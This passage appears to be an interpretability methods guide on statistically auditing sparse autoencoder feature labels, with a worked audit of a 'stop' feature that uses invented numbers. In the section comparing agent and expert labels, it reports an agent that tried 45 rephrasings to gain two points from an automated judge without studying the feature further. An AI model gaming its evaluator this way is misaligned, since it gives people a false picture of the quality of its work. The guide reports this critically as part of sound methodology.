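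| Pass | Pass | The label is right for this kind of text | The label is too broad, as "the word stop" is for "don't stop" | Close negatives | "In the tested texts, X makes the feature fire, and similar texts without X rarely do." |
| Pass | Fail | The feature responds to something the cited evidence shares with other texts, such as a word | The feature has a second, unrelated meaning | Replace the shared word in the unexpected texts with a synonym | "X makes the feature fire, but so does some text without X." |
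| Fail | Pass | The edit left other evidence for the concept in the text | The feature responds to something that accompanies the concept and is missing from the negatives | Joint deletion or a minimal rewrite | "The feature separates X from the tested lookalikes. What makes it fire is unknown." |
| Fail | Fail | The label is wrong | No short label fits the feature | Look for a pattern in a wide sample of firing contexts | "The tests do not support this label." |

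The "coffee" feature that also fires on "coffin" is an example of the second row. If it stops firing when "casket" replaces "coffin", it responds to the letters. If it keeps firing, it may have a second meaning related to burials.

A feature's failure to fire on the negatives is informative only if it fires on a fair share of the concept's instances, because a feature that rarely fires will pass any set of negatives. The wording should also state the test conditions, since a label tested on web text may fail on legal contracts. Lamsiyah and colleagues apply their grades of evidence to a specific claim under stated conditions.

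### Pass marks and sample sizes

It helps to write the pass mark as a count before running the test. Suppose the tester wants 95% confidence that the feature fires on fewer than 10% of confusable texts. With 60 negatives, the upper limit on the true rate is about 5% even if the feature never fires, 7.7% if it fires on one and 10.1% if it fires on two, so the label passes if the feature fires on at most one. If it fires on more, the true rate could still be below 10%, but the test hasn't shown it.

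Comparisons should use the same contexts wherever possible. The excess drop already does this by subtracting the control drop within each context. A judge comparing an old label with a new one should likewise test both on the same texts. Suppose the old label leads to the right prediction on 80 of 100 texts and the new one on 86. The strength of this evidence for the new label depends on how many texts the two disagree on, which the totals don't show. If they disagree on only six texts and the new label is right on all six, the chance of a result at least this favourable to it would be 1.6% if the labels were equally good. If they disagree on 30 texts and the new label is right on 18 of them and the old label on 12, that chance is 18%.

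A fixed sample size also has to stay fixed. A tester who checks the results after every few texts and stops at the first good one will pass too many labels. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, gives intervals for both situations. For the average of $n$ scores between 0 and 1, a 95% interval with $n$ chosen in advance extends on either side by

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2n}}$$

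which is 0.19 for 50 contexts. If the tester wants to be free to stop at any point, 0.05 becomes $6\times0.05/(\pi^2n^2)$, and the interval extends by 0.35. Asiaee also describes a method that narrows the interval when the scores vary little. In one experiment on GPT-2, he wanted to show that a group of 13 attention heads restores at least 90% of a behaviour on average. The simple method needed 1,875 test runs, and the adaptive one needed 102.

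### Auditing many labels

A feature that fires on 5% of confusable texts has a 4.6% chance of firing on none of the 60 tested. That may be an acceptable risk for one label. But suppose a team audits 1,000 labels, of which 100 are right and 900 are wrong and belong to features like this one. About 41 of the wrong labels pass by chance, so even if all 100 right labels pass, 29% of the passing labels are wrong.

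The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted error rate by the number of labels. To show that a firing rate is below 5%, a tester needs 59 negatives without a firing when testing one label, 149 per label when testing 100, and 194 per label when testing 1,000. A less strict method, often enough for a large dictionary, is to control the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of wrong labels among those that pass.

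*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) notes that such corrections are standard in genomics and neuroscience but have received less attention in interpretability. Khera, in *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation*, applies one to ablations. Of 89 candidate features for a GPT-2 task about indirect objects, six passed with the false discovery rate held at 5%, and five had published interpretations that fit the task. The 2025 paper's method found none on the same data. These experiments test a feature's effect on the output, but a label audit needs the same kind of correction.

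### Why a search cannot estimate a rate

In a fixed set, the tester chooses the negatives by a rule that ignores the activations, so the share that activates the feature estimates the share among all texts the rule could have produced. An adaptive search, like the one Gemini ran on the "reasoning" features, uses each result to decide what to try next and continues until it succeeds. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) points out that if a model makes any errors, someone can collect enough of them to build a test set on which it scores zero.

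Asiaee shows how to recover the rate when the tester knows how the search changed the sampling. Suppose 10% of confusable texts contain "can't stop", and the feature fires on 80% of those and on no others, so the true rate is 8%. After the first unexpected firing, the tester draws half of the texts by the original rule and half from "can't stop" texts only. Now 55% of the texts contain the phrase, and the feature fires on 44%. Giving each "can't stop" text a weight of $0.10/0.55\approx0.18$ brings the estimate back to 8%. This correction is impossible when a language model writes texts to activate the feature, because nobody knows how likely the original rule was to produce each text.

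Searching helps mainly when failures are rare. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) found failures of trained agents with 198 and 3,100 times fewer samples than random testing. But in an experiment by Asiaee where failures were common, random sampling needed a median of 88 runs to show that an explanation fell below a threshold, while the better of two adaptive methods needed 118. So a sensible order is to search for missing meanings while writing the label, then measure the firing rate on a fixed set.

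### A full audit of the "stop" feature

The numbers in this audit are invented. The first label is "'stop' directly after 'don't' or 'won't'". The tester collects 50 held-out contexts where the feature fires and 60 confusable negatives, each from a different document, and counts any activation above 1 as firing.

A firing context passes the deletion test if replacing the negated word (for example, "won't" with "will") and replacing "stop" with another verb each produce an excess drop of at least 0.5. The label needs 41 passes out of 50, which would show with 95% confidence that more than 70% of firing contexts would pass. The feature may fire at most once on the negatives.

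The label passes the deletion test with 42 of 50 contexts. In seven of the other eight, the marker marks no evidence because they contain "can't stop" or "couldn't stop". The label fails on the negatives because the feature fires on nine of them, each containing one of those phrases.

This result matches the second row of the table, so the tester looks for what these phrases share with "don't stop". Replacing "can't stop" with "cannot stop" turns the feature off, and it is also inactive on "never stop", so it seems to respond to the contraction rather than to negation in general. The revised label is "'stop' directly after a contraction ending in 'n't'".

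| | First label, first set | Revised label, first set again | Revised label, fresh set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contexts that pass the deletion test | 42 of 50 | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
| Negatives on which the feature fires | 9 of 60 | 0 of 51 | 4 of 60 |
| 95% upper limit on the firing rate | 25% | 6% | 15% |
| Verdict | Fails on negatives | Appears to pass both | Fails on negatives |

The tester could have predicted the excellent-looking result in the second row of the middle column without running anything, because the revision turned all nine unexpected firings into instances of the concept and the feature was already silent on the other 51 negatives. Any label rewritten to cover every known failure will get this result. The deletion score rises for a similar reason, since the new wording covers the seven contexts that prompted it.

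The fresh set comes from other documents, and readers check every negative against the revised label. The feature fires on four of the negatives, all with a short word between the negation and the verb, such as "don't ever stop". Four firings could fit a true rate below 10%, but the shared pattern makes it likely that the word "directly" in the label is wrong. The tester can publish the label with this exception or revise it again. A second revision needs a third set of contexts, because the fresh set has now influenced the wording. It is therefore worth setting several sets aside at the start.

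### Methods that revise labels

A label is easier to revise when it has separate parts. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, propose a small formal language for labels. A "symbol" matches an exact string, a "lexeme" matches all forms of a word, and a "field" matches a category such as colours. Labels can also put these parts in sequence, offer alternatives, or limit a match to a context such as politics. The first "stop" label would be

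`([:symbol don't:]|[:symbol won't:])[:symbol stop:]`

and the revision changes only the part before "stop". The notation forces a labeller to decide whether "stopping" counts, though "field" can be as vague as ordinary language. In tests on GPT-2 and Gemma features, these labels were about as accurate as ordinary ones and had a median length of 41 characters, compared with 55 and 139 for two standard methods. Boggust and colleagues used random texts as negatives, however, so the result says little about whether the labels are too broad.

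Other methods have language models revise labels in a loop. In *SAGE* (2025), one model proposes labels, another writes texts to test them, and a third uses the activations to accept, reject or refine each label. The agent in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) keeps several competing labels and tests each on 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 matched controls that should not. If different labels do about equally well, it reports that the feature has several meanings. Even if the feature fires on none of the 12 controls, its true firing rate on such texts could still be 22%, so this test is better for choosing between labels than for confirming that one is right. *From Input to Output* (2026) revises hypotheses about a feature's input, output and function together until they meet all the criteria or the revisions stop. As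 in the "stop" audit, a label that passes at the end of such a loop still needs to be tested on new texts.

*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses activations to train the explainer, the model that writes the labels. The explainer proposes several labels for a feature, and a language model writes texts that fit each one. The label whose texts produce the highest activation becomes the preferred example, and a plausible label with clearly lower activation becomes the rejected one. Two rounds of training on these pairs make the explainer more likely to write labels like the preferred ones. One label went from "HTML tags and their attributes" to a wrong guess about table footnotes and finally to the tags for superscript. Only the texts written from the final version activated the feature, and all of them did.

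On one layer of Gemma-2-9B, the trained explainer's labels scored 46% on a test of how reliably texts written from a label activate the feature. Neuronpedia's default labels scored 21%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's scored 40%. But the training score is the highest activation among the texts, which rewards labels that are too narrow or that list many keywords. One label names the programming language Dart, its core library, one particular file, a class called "Zone" and the terms "async" and "Future". A text containing most of these activated the feature strongly, but that doesn't show which of them matter. The rejected examples are labels, not texts, so training never directly penalises a label for missing a second meaning.

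### A comparison with human experts

In a 2026 LessWrong post, Parkhamchuk and Payne tested whether an agent could write better labels than Delphi, EleutherAI's standard labelling library. They first examined Delphi's labels for 50 Gemma features and judged 19 inadequate. Seven were too broad or too narrow, seven missed that the feature is mainly about the output, two were factually wrong and three were hard to read. Their agent could write positive and negative examples, make minimal pairs and steer the model. Human interpretability researchers also wrote labels, using Neuronpedia. A language model then scored the labels for 27 features.

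| Labels by | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% | 83.8% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% | 67.6% |

The embedding score measures whether a label is closer in meaning to contexts where the feature fires than to other contexts. The post's summary compares the average scores of the agent (82%) and Delphi (84%) with the experts' score on detection alone (58%). The experts' average was 67.6%, still well below the other two.

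Parkhamchuk and Payne read this as weak evidence that the scores have a ceiling, set by features that no short label describes well. Their examples suggest that the scoring is at least part of the problem. For one feature, an expert's label covered "so far", "thus far" and "to date" and scored 59% in detection, while Delphi's label, which named only "so far", scored 97.5%. The experts had tried to cover weak activations and exceptions, and the judge handled these qualifications badly. If the judge gives more careful labels lower scores, we can't infer from similar scores for Delphi and the agent how close either is to a limit set by the features.

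The agent also learned to tailor its labels to the judge. On one feature it tried 45 rephrasings of its label to gain two percentage points, without investigating the feature any further. A simple script that tried several strategies and kept the highest-scoring label beat both Delphi and the agent. Choosing the best of many labels by their score on one set of texts inflates the winning label's score, just as the old contexts inflated the score of the revised "stop" label.

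### A faulty feature or a faulty explainer

Rewriting a label helps only if the feature has a pattern to describe. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) built a tool that helps people distinguish faults in the feature from faults in the explainer. They tested it with three experts on all 16,384 features from one layer of Gemma-2-9B.

The experts first looked for pairs of features that divide a concept arbitrarily. For example, one feature fired on words beginning with "sta" except "state", which had its own feature. For the remaining features, they compared 20 firing contexts with labels from three explainers. If the labels missed a visible pattern in the spelling or the topic, the experts attributed the failure to the explainer. If the contexts had no visible pattern, they attributed it to noisy activation of the feature.

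After a classifier had extended each expert's decisions to the whole layer, 45% to 51% of the features counted as well explained and 43% to 46% as noisy. Taken at face value, this means that rewriting the labels would not fix most failures, which require a better autoencoder. But each expert had assigned a final category to only about 100 features. On 233 features that one of the researchers re-examined with help from a language model, the experts' combined categories reached an average F1 of 0.62, where 1 is perfect agreement. Kim and colleagues scored the classifier's decisions separately, and those decisions reached only 0.23 to 0.29. The finding that noisy features are common is therefore more reliable than the exact shares, and the verdict on any single feature is weak. A "noisy" feature may also have several meanings, or be easier to describe by its effect on the output.

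If a label fails both tests, the tester can have two people look for a pattern in the firing contexts before they read any label, following the experts' procedure. One of the three experts read the explainers' suggestions first and later reversed three decisions, which Kim and colleagues attribute to anchoring. Any pattern the two readers find becomes the next label to test, but if they find none, it is better to leave the feature unlabeled.

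### What to report

A short report is enough for someone else to check or repeat an audit. This one covers the revised "stop" label.

| Item | Entry for the "stop" feature |
|---|---|
| Claim | The feature fires on "stop" directly after a contraction ending in "n't", and because of both words. |
| Contexts | 50 firing contexts from documents not used to write or revise the label. |
| Edits | Replace the contraction with a positive form and measure on "stop". Separately, replace "stop" and measure on the new verb. |
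| Negatives | 60 texts, chosen without looking at activations and checked by two readers. |
| Controls | Replacements of the same length in uncited text before "stop", in the same contexts. |
| Thresholds | Firing means an activation above 1. The label passes with at least 41 of 50 deletions and at most 1 firing on 60 negatives, both fixed in advance. |
| Results | 46 of 50 deletions passed. The feature fired on 4 of 60 negatives (95% upper limit 15%), all with a word between the contraction and "stop". This was the first revision and its only fresh test. |
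| Not tested | Coverage, including capitals and other spellings; close negatives; other languages; any effect on the output. |
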